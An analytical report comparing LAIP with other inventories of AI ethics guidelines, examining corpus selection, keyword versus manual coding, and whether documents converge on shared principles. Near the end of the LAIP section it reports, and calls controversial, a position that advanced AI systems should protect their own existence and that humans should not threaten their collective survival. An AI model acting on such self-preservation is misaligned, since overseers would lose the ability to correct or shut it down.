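# Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP) compared with other inventories of AI ethics guidelines

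## AI principles documents and how they are compared

Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP) is one of four projects that, between 2018 and 2020, collected and compared the ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) issued by governments, companies and other bodies. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, who built it at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described it in a short paper, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, in December 2018. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, launched its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* in 2019 and revised it in April 2020. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of the Swiss university ETH Zurich published their review, *Artificial Intelligence*, in September 2019. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center released *Principled Artificial Intelligence* as a draft in June 2019 and as a full report in January 2020.

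This report uses "inventory" for all four, although one is a database and another a journal article. Their conclusions differ even though they draw on overlapping documents. The differences come partly from the documents and partly from how each team chose, read and counted them.

### What a principles document is

A principles document, often called a guideline, is a published text in which an organisation states how people should develop, use or govern AI. It is usually a list, with a heading and a sentence or two for each item. Zeng and colleagues took such lists to express their proposers' "values and attitudes" towards AI.

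The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference in California in January 2017, where the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought together AI researchers and entrepreneurs. According to the organisers' account, published that month, small groups discussed "what basic principles we could all agree on" (Future of Life Institute, 2017). The conference produced a list of 23 principles, which anyone can sign. *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) includes principles on conduct within the research community (teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety), privacy, shared prosperity and strict controls on systems that improve themselves.

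In June 2018 Google published principles for its own products. It listed seven objectives, including being socially beneficial, avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons. Unlike a conference that addresses a whole field, a company has managers who can apply the rules it writes. Google described the seven objectives as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions.

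The third example comes from governments. On 22 May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy. According to its press release (OECD, 2019), all 36 countries that were then members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

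None of the three is law. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a report for the Council of Europe, classes principles and guidelines as soft law, meaning norms that an organisation publishes to guide conduct but that are not legally binding. Soft law can still have consequences. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), unlike an OECD Decision, creates no legal duty, but it carries a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow it. The OECD's older privacy guidelines, also non-binding, underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. The EU now also has a binding statute, the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) gives the maximum fine for companies that break the Act's transparency rules as €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

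### Why organisations issued so many

Jessica Fjeld, who led the Harvard work, recalled that in early 2018 a new set of principles seemed to turn up "every other day" (*Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Berkman Klein Center). *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) examined 88 documents from 2016 to July 2019. Public bodies wrote 50 of them, companies 20 and non-governmental organisations 18.

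The same paper proposes six motives for issuing such documents, in three pairs. The first pair concerns ends, which may be to benefit society or to gain an economic or political advantage. The second concerns the audience, since a document can help an organisation plan its own conduct or influence others, for instance by persuading legislators that regulation can wait. The third concerns appearances, as an issuer may want to look responsible or look like a leader. The pairs are independent, so a single document can serve several motives. India's national strategy is unusually explicit about leadership, listing the countries that had already published AI strategies and concluding that India must "take the plunge". Mexico's strategy anticipates an "early mover advantage".

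Schiff and colleagues concede that they have no systematic method for inferring motives, and that stated motives may differ from real ones. Google's motives, for example, are hard to infer. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reports that Google's AI principles followed a letter in which more than 4,000 employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to assess drone footage. The promise not to build weapons could be a sincere change of policy, an attempt to calm staff, or a message to customers and regulators. The text of the principles is consistent with all three. Google also said in the principles that it would continue other work with the military.

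Critics speak of "ethics washing", which AlgorithmWatch explains as technology companies' use of ethical language to avoid regulation and fend off criticism. Its researchers went further, arguing that guidelines in general serve the interests of the institutions behind them. That seems right, but the texts still have some value as evidence. A count of principles measures what organisations were willing to say in public, not necessarily what they believe or do.

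Organisations have continued to publish AI principles since the initial wave of such documents. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation, unveiled ten Dumfries House Principles on AI. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) notes that the principles carry no penalties, but that powerful AI companies have put their names to them and critics could later quote them back at those companies.

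### The choices behind a comparison

In *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project*, Hilligoss (2019) asked whether the many lists of AI principles in circulation were "wildly divergent" or had enough in common to suggest emerging norms. Anyone who compares the lists must first make several decisions, each of which can change the result.

The results of a comparison depend partly on which documents a project includes in its corpus, the set it collects and analyses. Schiff and colleagues included documents ranging from one-page codes to strategies of more than a hundred pages, and many of their 50 public-sector texts were broad policy strategies that included a discussion of ethics. A collector who wanted only free-standing lists of principles would probably discard many of those 50, and governments would then seem much less active. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20 countries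 welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD text, so a corpus that includes both counts much the same ideas twice. Looser borrowing is also common. Malta's strategy, for example, names the Asilomar principles as a guide. Two documents may match because two groups reached the same view independently, or because one group had read the other's work.

The texts also change, and an inventory records their wording as it stood when the inventory was compiled. The OECD revised its Recommendation in 2023 and again in 2024, and Google updated its principles in February 2025.

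Language also narrows the corpus, and it leaves larger gaps for some countries than for others, because a team that reads only English will miss a ministry's guidelines in Korean unless someone has translated them. AlgorithmWatch said in *Launch of our ‘AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory’* that it assumed many more guidelines existed than it knew of, partly because its staff lacked the necessary languages and partly because some issuers had not announced theirs widely.

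Even within one language, the documents are hard to find because they are grey literature, which, as Jobin and colleagues point out, conventional scholarly databases do not index. Collectors instead use other people's lists, search engines, the references in documents they already have, or submissions from the public. These methods all favour texts that somebody has already noticed. Collectors will find Google's principles by any of them, but may miss those of a small professional body altogether.

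The next step is coding, which means labelling the passages of a text by the idea they express. Either people or software can do it. Software is fast and consistent, but it matches words and can miss their meaning. The Asilomar list, for example, uses the word "fair" once, in an item on research funding that includes the question of how to make legal systems "more fair and efficient". A program that searches for "fair" would count this as a concern for fairness in AI, though a human reader might well not. Human readers catch such cases, but they are slow and they disagree, so a careful project has at least two people code the same text and then settle their differences.

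The coder also needs a rule for how much a document must say about an idea for it to count. In many comparisons, a document gets full credit for a single mention. Google's principles contain the word "transparency" once, in a sentence about the use of personal data. The OECD devotes one of its five principles to transparency and explainability, and lists four purposes for the information that developers and operators should provide. Under a one-mention rule, the two documents score the same. Counting an idea only if it has its own heading would give them different scores, but it would also lower the scores of issuers who write in continuous prose or put two ideas under one heading.

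The last choice is how broad to make each category, the heading under which an inventory groups ideas. I think readers of the results notice this choice least.

Issuers place the same idea under different principles. Google lists a person's ability to contest an automated decision under accountability, while the OECD lists it under transparency. In its 2024 revision, the OECD moved its text on traceability, the ability to trace how a system reached an output, to the accountability principle because it considered that a better fit. A researcher who codes the documents by the issuers' headings reproduces these inconsistencies, while one who creates new headings has to decide which ideas belong together.

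### Coverage, prevalence and convergence

This coding produces a grid with a row for each document, a column for each category and a tick wherever a document mentions a category. The ticks in a row give a document's coverage, which is the share of the inventory's categories that it mentions. A document that mentions eight of ten categories has a coverage of 80%. Prevalence is calculated from a column and is the share of documents in the corpus that mention that category. If 30 of 40 documents mention privacy, the prevalence of privacy is 75%.

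Average coverage and average prevalence are equal over the whole grid, since both are the number of ticks divided by the number of cells. But coverage measures the breadth of a document, which depends on the list of categories. Adding a column for superintelligence, which few issuers discuss, would lower the coverage of most documents even though their text is unchanged. Prevalence measures how popular an idea is, so it depends on which issuers are in the corpus.

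High prevalence is the usual evidence that documents from different issuers converge on the same principles, but it can depend heavily on how broadly coders define each principle. Suppose that a software company, a development charity and a consumers' association each publish a one-line document on AI. The company asks for "unbiased data", the charity for "equal access" and the association for "a right to appeal". A coder who counts only bias as fairness finds the principle in one document, while a coder who also counts equality, access and appeal finds it in all three.

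| Issuer (invented) | Request | Narrow fairness category | Wide fairness category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | "unbiased data" | yes | yes |
| Development charity | "equal access" | no | yes |
| Consumers' association | "a right to appeal" | no | yes |
| Prevalence of fairness | | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Both coders classified the same documents without making a mistake, yet one could report that fairness is a concern in only a minority of them and the other that all of them support it.

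A bank that uses software to decide on loans, for example, could satisfy the company by correcting its data, while offering the service only in rich districts and hearing no appeals. It could also hear every appeal but keep using skewed data. The three issuers want different things from the bank, which the 100% figure does not show. But a coder who uses the narrow category and counts only bias will miss that all three requests plausibly come from the same worry, that AI will treat some people unjustly.

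Even a narrower category does not guarantee agreement. Two companies may both promise to avoid unfair bias but mean different things by it. Google acknowledged in its principles that telling fair from unfair biases "is not always simple, and differs across cultures and societies".

In LAIP, Zeng and colleagues listed "bias" as a keyword for Fairness but put "equal" and "equity" under a separate topic, Share. Jobin and colleagues grouped bias, equality, access, redress and the ability to challenge a decision into one category, justice and fairness. The two inventories' percentages for fairness are therefore comparable only after checking which ideas each team counted.

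## LAIP: linking principles by keyword

LAIP is a website and the method behind it, which searches principles documents for keywords. Yi Zeng, who leads the project, and his two co-authors on the 2018 paper worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. A research centre under China's Ministry of Science and Technology supported the work. According to the Berggruen Institute's profile page *Yi Zeng*, he also held a fellowship there from 2018 to 2020, partly to analyse "the global landscape of AI Principles".

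On the project's page, Zeng and colleagues say they aim to find out how far the documents "share common values, differ and complete each other". They start from the view that no set of principles can be complete for every scenario and reach the same conclusion in the paper, but the counts support it less well than one might expect.

### Twenty-seven documents

Zeng and colleagues collected 27 documents on the general governance of AI, leaving out technical standards and older principles for robots. They usually took only the headings of the principles from each document, and added some of the text underneath when a heading made no sense alone. Jobin and colleagues later collected many of the same documents.

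| Group | Documents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations | 13 | Asilomar AI Principles, Montreal Declaration, UNI Global Union |
| Governments | 4 | Japan's communications ministry (two documents), a House of Lords committee, the European Group on Ethics |
| Industry | 10 | Google, SAP, Sony |

The groups are less clear-cut than they look. The non-profits include a trade body, the Information Technology Industry Council. OpenAI counts as industry, although it called itself a non-profit at the time, according to a footnote. Microsoft and IBM each supplied two of the ten industry documents.

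Only one entry is Chinese, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. The paper's reference list credits them to a "HAIP Initiative", at a web address belonging to the authors' institute. *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Heath, 2020), which summarizes a study by Danit Gal, names Zeng as the leader of these principles. The LAIP paper does not mention this. Zeng, its lead author, had therefore led the drafting of one of the documents being compared and also helped choose the topics for comparison. This did not necessarily distort the counts, but readers should have been told.

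Other Chinese documents are probably missing because they had not been published yet. According to Zeng's 2020 talk *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, the Beijing AI Principles appeared in May 2019 and China's national governance principles in June 2019.

### How a document earns a tick

Zeng and colleagues first chose ten topics and manually listed keywords for each. The last topic covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across all mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass people.

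| Topic | Some of its keywords |
|---|---|
| Humanity | well-being, dignity, common good |
| Collaboration | partnership, cooperation, dialogue |
| Share | equal, equity, inequality |
| Fairness | fairness, justice, bias |
| Transparency | explainable, intelligible, audit |
| Privacy | personal information, data protection |
| Security | cyberattack, hacks, confidential |
| Safety | verification, test, human control |
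| Accountability | accountability, responsibility |
| AGI/ASI | AGI, superintelligence |

A short list misses a lot, because a document may use "unfair" where the list has "fairness". Zeng and colleagues therefore lengthened the lists with word2vec, an algorithm that represents each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It sets these numbers by learning to predict which words occur near each other in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The team used vectors that Google had already trained on news articles.

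They then measured how close each candidate word was to a keyword by cosine similarity. For two vectors *a* and *b*, the formula is

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their directions matter. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. With invented two-number vectors, (4, 3) and (3, 4) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (4, 3) and (3, −4) score 0.

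The team ranked the candidates by this score, from closest to furthest, and dropped the first word whose meaning had clearly strayed from the keyword, along with everything below it. They also added some phrases with similar meanings. The cut-off is a human judgement, although the procedure otherwise looks automatic, and it can discard a good synonym that ranks just below the first bad one.

A document counts as covering a topic if any word on the expanded keyword list appears in it at least once. For "fairness", the procedure added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". Google's promise to avoid unfair bias contains two matches but gets only one tick. The single "fair" in the Asilomar list would also be enough for a tick, although the original keyword "fairness" would not have matched it.

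Keyword matching can depend on the exact form of a word. The UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) sets out a code, proposed by a House of Lords committee that April, that calls for AI to operate on principles of "intelligibility and fairness". "Fairness" is a keyword, so the code covers Fairness. But the keyword under Transparency is "intelligible", so this sentence counts towards Transparency only if the longer list also contains "intelligibility".

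The last step was to store the links between documents in two standard web data formats, RDF and OWL. RDF records facts as three-part statements, such as (Google's principles, mention, bias), and OWL defines the kinds of things and relations that these statements can contain. If a second statement places "bias" under Fairness, a program can follow the links from Google's principles to every other document on that topic. Visitors to the website can search by keyword, or pick a paragraph and see similar ones from other documents.

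### Where matching words fails

Zeng and colleagues found many more topics with the longer keyword lists, and took this to mean that the analysis had become more accurate. But finding more topics shows only that the search had become more sensitive. Someone would have to read the passages to check whether the additional topics were identified correctly, and the team reported no such check.

"Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" acknowledges that the same word can mean different things in different documents, and gives "race" as an example. In the Asilomar principles it refers to an arms race, so it belongs with Collaboration. In the principles of UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, it appears beside gender and sexual orientation, so it belongs with Fairness. Word2vec cannot separate the two meanings because it gives each spelling a single vector, which blends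 all the word's meanings. "Self-improvement" is also ambiguous. The Asilomar principles treat it as a danger in advanced AI systems, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asks researchers to improve themselves.

"Race" is not one of LAIP's hand-picked keywords, but some of the keywords have the same problem. The keyword "share" is meant to find concern for equality. In the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018), one of the two Japanese government documents, service providers "share incident information" with their users as a security measure. A program that searched the full text would count this phrase under Share.

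Two principles can be correctly matched by keyword and still differ in purpose. Zeng and colleagues point out that one issuer may want transparency to expose unfair decisions, and another to trace a malfunction. The Asilomar principles separate the two as "Judicial Transparency" and "Failure Transparency", but most of the other documents do not.

### What the counts showed

One document covered all ten topics. SAP's principles missed three (Share, Accountability and AGI/ASI) and tied for 14th place, which implies that 13 of the 27 documents covered at least eight topics. The documents therefore overlap a lot, although the LAIP paper stresses how incomplete each one is. Most of the documents did not address AGI or superintelligence.

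In a second ranking, which counted keywords instead of topics, SAP rose to tenth because its principles discuss the topics they do cover at some length. The Harmonious AI Principles, which mention eight topics but in little detail, fell from joint seventh to 16th.

Zeng and colleagues also compared how often the three groups of issuers mentioned each topic. Companies mentioned collaboration more, and security and privacy less. Governments mentioned security more, and accountability less than academia did. Zeng and colleagues suggest that privacy and security are sensitive subjects for companies, which is plausible, but the counts don't test it.

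"Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" used t-tests to decide which differences were significant. A difference counted as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. But ten topics and three pairs of groups allow 30 comparisons, so one or two would pass on average if the groups did not differ at all. The paper reports no correction for this.

The claim about accountability is the weakest. Zeng and colleagues write that governments "would not like to mention accountability", based on four documents. The same expert body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, wrote the two Japanese ones. Another is from a House of Lords committee, which is part of the British parliament and does not speak for the government.

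The texts do not support the claim either. The tenth principle in the 2018 draft by the Conference toward AI Network Society, "Principle of accountability", asks companies that provide or use AI to answer to consumers and to people their services affect indirectly, for instance by announcing the risks and setting up a consultation desk. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, went further. EGE (2018) included one principle headed "Responsibility" and another headed "Rule of law and accountability", and urged governments to clarify who is liable for damage that autonomous systems cause.

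The Lords committee's code fits the claim better, since its five sentences contain neither "accountability" nor "responsibility". LAIP counted only the code, but the committee also addressed the subject separately. According to the UK Parliament's announcement, the committee recommended that the Law Commission, which reviews the law, examine whether existing liability rules are sufficient when AI causes harm.

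So at least two of the four government documents give accountability a principle of its own. Government documents may still use the word less often than academic ones do, but that is all the t-test could show. A difference in wording in a very small sample is weak evidence of what governments want to avoid.

### Complementary principles and "harmonious" AI

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the documents complement one another. They argue for combining them in a comprehensive framework rather than simply adopting one.

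If one document leaves out privacy and another leaves out safety, a framework that combines them can include both. Combining documents works less well when they disagree, as some of those quoted in "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" do. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, recommended that for the foreseeable future AI systems should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control". The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wrote that AI must follow the society's guidelines "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". Anyone who combines the two has to explain how a member of society can also always be subordinate. The paper presents such passages as diverse perspectives for the framework to incorporate, and does not explain how to settle a conflict.

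Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles ends by recommending that universities and companies pay more attention to safety, that more issuers plan for AGI and superintelligence, and that the field move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" design, which would treat people and future AI alike as "cognitive living systems". The second recommendation responds to a gap in the keyword search results. The third does not come from the counts, since none of the ten topics measures harmony.

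It does match the earlier principles whose development Zeng led. Heath reports that their goal is harmony between people and machines through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. They include the ideas that AI should have privacy and that people should not be biased against machines.

*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023), which shares two of LAIP's three authors, later developed the position in more detail. It describes AGI and superintelligence as forms of life. Under its principles, such systems should protect their own existence as long as this endangers nobody else, and people should not threaten the survival of these systems as a group unless the systems pose an extreme risk to human existence. The idea of a shared society also appears in the title of *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues,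 2025). The position is philosophically serious but controversial, and a reader of the 2018 paper could easily mistake it for a result of the survey.

### From 27 documents to more than 100

By the end of October 2020 LAIP listed at least 76 documents. Zeng said in the 2020 talk that none of them covered more than 70% of the "finer topics", and concluded again that the documents "complete each other".

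Two years earlier, one document had covered 100% of the topics. Dividing topics more finely lowers coverage by itself, so the drop does not mean that the documents had become narrower. Suppose that LAIP split Transparency into four parts: explaining decisions, predicting behaviour, auditing systems and tracing faults. A document that mentions only explaining decisions would have covered the whole topic before the split, but only a quarter of it afterwards. If the same happened with all ten topics, its coverage would fall from 100% to 25% with no change in its text.

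If every topic is split into the same number of parts, a document's coverage can fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise. Mentioning one part is enough to cover the broad topic, but after the split a document must mention every part to get full coverage. If the topics were narrow enough, no document would cover them all, so the 70% ceiling is poor evidence that the documents need to be combined.

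The database kept growing after Zeng's talk. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, says it contains over 100 frameworks and cites the website, under the name "Safe and Ethical AI (SEA) Platform Network", as it stood on 30 May 2024. The site was therefore still online then, but it is unclear whether anyone has maintained it since.

Younas, a philosopher at another institute of the same academy, finds "deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity" in LAIP, whereas its creators stressed that the documents differ and complement each other. Younas lists ten shared concerns, including fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and human dignity, and argues that contact between cultures is already producing a common ethics.

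Younas bases this on "our own interpretive reading" of LAIP's keyword list and does not count how many documents mention each concern. LAIP's makers wrote the original keywords, so the list mainly shows what they decided to look for. A concern can appear on it without being widespread. For example, AGI/ASI was one of the ten topics in 2018, although most of the documents did not address it.

Younas also observes that many frameworks refer to or echo others, which fits the argument that ethics develops through exchange. Younas accepts that fairness might mean equal rights in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third, but a keyword search cannot distinguish these meanings. To support the claim of convergence, Younas would need to show how common each concern is, preferably by region, and examine the passages in which the keywords appear.

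## The ETH Zurich review of 84 guidelines

Jobin and colleagues, who worked in a health ethics laboratory at ETH Zurich, read and coded the 84 documents by hand, whereas LAIP searched for keywords. They found that five principles each appear in more than half of the documents, but that the organizations that issued them differ over what the principles mean and require.

### Building the corpus

No single database of AI guidelines existed, so the team adapted PRISMA, a procedure from medical research for finding and filtering sources for a review. They began with four existing web pages of links to guidelines. Paula Boddington kept one at Oxford, Alan Winfield had one on a personal blog, and the Future of Life Institute, which had issued the Asilomar principles, ran the other two. The pages supplied 68 candidates, and 27 remained after the team applied its criteria and removed duplicates.

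The team then ran six Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", after logging out and erasing cookies to reduce the effect of earlier browsing on the results. The first 30 results of each search led to 13 new documents and the next 170 to another 15, for a total of 28 from 1,200 links. The team found 17 more through references in the documents it already had, and added 12 recent ones up to 23 April 2019, bringing the total to 84.

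To qualify, a document had to come from an institution rather than an individual author, concern AI and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the researchers spoke. The review excluded legislation, official standards, academic papers, journalism and blog articles.

The team also included documents that were not labelled as principles, such as the recommendations from a report on malicious uses of AI and from three reports by the AI Now Institute, an American research centre. They often coded only the relevant part of long texts. From the House of Lords report, for example, they took only the short code that LAIP had also used.

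Companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States produced 21 and the United Kingdom 13, together 40% of the corpus. (In an earlier preprint, Jobin and colleagues counted 20 and 14 because they placed one American foundation in Britain.) European bodies and the other EU member states produced 19, and Japan four. None of the documents has a Chinese issuer, and African and South American countries are represented only through international bodies such as UNESCO.

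AI Now has three of the 84 entries, and IBM, Microsoft, Intel, IEEE and the US National Science and Technology Council have two each. The two IEEE entries are successive versions of one document, so any principle that IEEE kept in the second version counts twice.

### Eleven categories

One researcher tagged all the relevant text and produced 3,457 codes. Of these, 1,180 concerned ethical principles. The rest covered matters such as technical methods, risks and who should act. Two researchers then sorted the codes on principles into 13 categories and merged two of these into others, leaving 11.

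The researchers took the codes from the documents but relied on the ethics literature for the categories. "Non-maleficence", the duty not to cause harm, and "beneficence", the duty to do good, are terms from medical ethics. The researchers counted a company's promise of "safety" or "security" under non-maleficence even if the company never used that word.

| Category | Documents (of 84) | Prevalence | Some of the codes |
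|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | bias, equality, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | safety, security, harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | privacy, personal information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | well-being, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | consent, choice |
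| Trust | 28 | 33% | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | social security, cohesion |

No category appears in every document. Jobin and colleagues describe an emerging convergence on the first five because each appears in more than half. The cut-off is reasonable, but beneficence missed it by only two documents, so the exact number of five is not very important.

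The categories also differ in breadth. Justice and fairness includes more than a dozen codes, while trust and dignity have one each. Given these differences, privacy's count is the most convincing of the five, since it appeared in 47 documents despite its narrow definition.

Based on these totals, anywhere from 0 to 47 of the 84 documents could mention all five principles. Transparency is missing from 11 documents, justice from 16, non-maleficence and responsibility from 24 each, and privacy from 37. Those 112 gaps are enough for every document to lack at least one of the five, but it is also possible that all 47 documents that mention privacy mention the other four. On average, a document mentions 5.3 of the eleven categories, but not necessarily the most common ones.

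### Where documents that name the same principle diverge

Jobin and colleagues then compared the passages within each category. They found that the documents differ on what a principle means, why it is important, which issues or people it applies to, and how to implement it.

Interpretations of responsibility, for example, can differ widely. Sage, a British software company, wanted AI itself to be accountable in a human-like way. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British research funder, held that only humans can be responsible for what a machine does. Both documents count towards the 60, although their positions are nearly opposite.

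The reasons for transparency vary too. Most documents that give a reason present transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. Others cite legal requirements or a wish to win trust, and a few connect it with democracy. Issuers that call for beneficence differ over who should benefit. Companies tend to mention their customers, whereas the Montreal Declaration, which came out of a Canadian university, includes "all sentient creatures".

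Disagreements about implementation often depend on who issued the guidelines. Data protection offices and non-profits are the main advocates of auditing systems and how their owners use them. Companies more often propose technical solutions. A company could therefore meet its own transparency guideline with software that explains individual decisions, while still refusing the outside inspection a regulator wants.

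A document can count towards a category while arguing against the usual view of it. Many of the 28 documents that mention trust call for more trust in AI, but one, by a French commission on research ethics, warns against trusting it too much.

Two principles can also conflict depending on how people implement them. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need ever larger and more diverse datasets to "unbias" AI, which might conflict with giving people more control over their data.

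Suppose a hospital's program for detecting skin cancer works badly on dark skin because its training photographs mostly show pale skin. The hospital should collect more photographs of dark-skinned patients under a guideline that pursues fairness through representative data. But under a guideline that protects privacy through individual control, each of those patients may refuse, or withdraw a photograph later. If many refuse, the program stays biased unless the hospital violates their privacy by using their photographs anyway.

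The hospital could avoid the dilemma by recruiting enough volunteers, but that takes time and money. In the meantime, it would have to decide whether to stop using the program, which may be helping patients with pale skin. A guideline that only lists fairness and privacy doesn't settle this, and Jobin and colleagues found that the documents were unclear about which principles should take priority.

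### The overlap with LAIP

According to the published lists, 21 of LAIP's 27 documents are also in the ETH Zurich corpus. Jobin and colleagues cited the LAIP paper as an earlier assessment but did not use it as a source list. They found the shared documents through their own search, which suggests that these were the best-known texts of the time.

The selection rules explain two of the six absences. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed three rules for AI in the *New York Times*, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published ten in the online magazine *Slate*. Both wrote in the press as individuals.

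The other four are harder to explain. Stanford University's three ideas appeared in a web post that introduced its new AI initiative, which the team may have treated as a blog article, although they did include a blog post by the software company Unity. LAIP has two IBM texts, from 2017 and 2018, and the ETH Zurich list has only one of them. (It gives the title of the 2018 text but refers readers to the 2017 page, so it is unclear which one the team coded.)

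The last two are the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (the only Chinese document in LAIP) and Japan's *Draft AI Utilization Principles*. No rule clearly excludes either, and the corpus contains an earlier draft from the same Japanese body, so the search probably missed them. Checking LAIP's list would have found both.

The ETH Zurich corpus also has 63 documents that LAIP lacks. Publication date explains few of these absences, since only six of the 84 documents are dated 2019, although several are undated. The main reason is that Zeng and colleagues wanted itemised principles for AI in general, while the Zurich team also accepted specialised texts, such as the Royal College of Physicians' recommendations on AI in health, and broad government plans like South Korea's.

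The two teams sometimes classified the same passage differently. The Asilomar principles warn against an arms race. Zeng and colleagues assigned this warning to Collaboration, while Jobin and colleagues discussed it under non-maleficence. Both readings make sense, because avoiding a race requires cooperation and prevents harm.

A broader heading could have changed the main result. LAIP's Humanity topic includes well-being, freedom and dignity, which the Zurich team divided among beneficence, freedom and autonomy, and dignity. None of these three categories appeared in half of the documents. But if at least two documents mention freedom or dignity without beneficence, a merged category would have appeared in more than half, and the review would have reported convergence on six principles.

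### Limitations

Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that searching grey literature is harder to repeat, and more open to bias, than searching a scholarly database. They also say that their choice of languages may have skewed the corpus towards English, and that their coding has the usual limits of qualitative analysis. Two researchers analysed the material to reduce subjective bias, but one of them did the initial tagging alone, and they do not report how often the two agreed.

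Language only partly explains the lack of Chinese documents, because the corpus includes Japanese and Korean texts in translation. Timing probably mattered too. The team warned that new documents might appear after their search ended on 23 April 2019, and the Beijing AI Principles and the OECD's Recommendation both followed in May.

### Do larger reviews find the same convergence?

Ienca and Vayena expanded the review to 116 documents in 2020, and the same five principles were the most common. Transparency appeared in 101 documents and justice in 97. Beneficence appeared in 58, or half. The set now included three Chinese documents, but still none from an African or South American country.

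The update is a weak independent test. Ienca and Vayena took documents from the 2019 review and the Harvard report, among other sources, and sorted the new material into the eleven existing categories, so a different set of principles was unlikely to emerge.

In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues compared 200 documents from 37 countries. The team, most of whom worked in Brazil, could read Portuguese and Spanish as well as English, French and German. Each member coded a share of the documents, and one person then reviewed them all. The team sorted the principles into 17 groups, including some that the Zurich team had not separated out, such as children's rights, labour rights and truthfulness.

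Corrêa and colleagues' five most common groups were transparency, reliability and safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability. Reliability and safety replaced non-maleficence in the top five largely because the two reviews grouped principles differently. The Zurich team counted safety and security as non-maleficence, while Corrêa and colleagues put them with reliability and trustworthiness, in a group that appeared in 78% of documents, and combined the rest of non-maleficence with beneficence.

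The ETH Zurich researchers also found that guidelines used the same terms with different meanings. The Internet Society, a non-profit, associated fairness with AI that provides "socio-economic opportunities for all", whereas New Zealand's AI Forum defined it as AI systems not causing unjust harm. A system that created opportunities only for the rich, without unjustly harming anyone, would meet the second definition but not the first.

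The larger corpus is still geographically unbalanced, with 58 documents from the United States and 24 from the United Kingdom, compared with 11 from China, seven from Latin America and one from Africa. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that a search for guidelines misses work that takes other forms, and note that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection laws. A lack of guidelines is therefore poor evidence that a country is uninterested in AI ethics.

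This review is not fully independent either, because Corrêa and colleagues started from the LAIP database, which then had 90 documents, and AlgorithmWatch's inventory, which had 167. They published their data and criticised earlier reviews, including the one from Zurich, for not releasing theirs in a form others could use to replicate the findings.

*Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, a 2026 preprint, appears to reanalyse their dataset. It also covers 200 guidelines and 17 principles, and reports the same 78% reliability. It puts transparency at 82.5% and fairness at 75.5%, but children's rights at only 6%. The guidelines date from 2014 to 2022, so the analysis cannot show whether newer documents still converge.

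Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) collected the largest corpus, 436 documents, and analysed it quantitatively in *Mapping AI ethics*. They report that their results support earlier qualitative reviews but add nuance, because some themes have spread throughout AI ethics while others remain specific. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes a 2022 review of 70 guidelines in which transparency, privacy and accountability were the most common principles.

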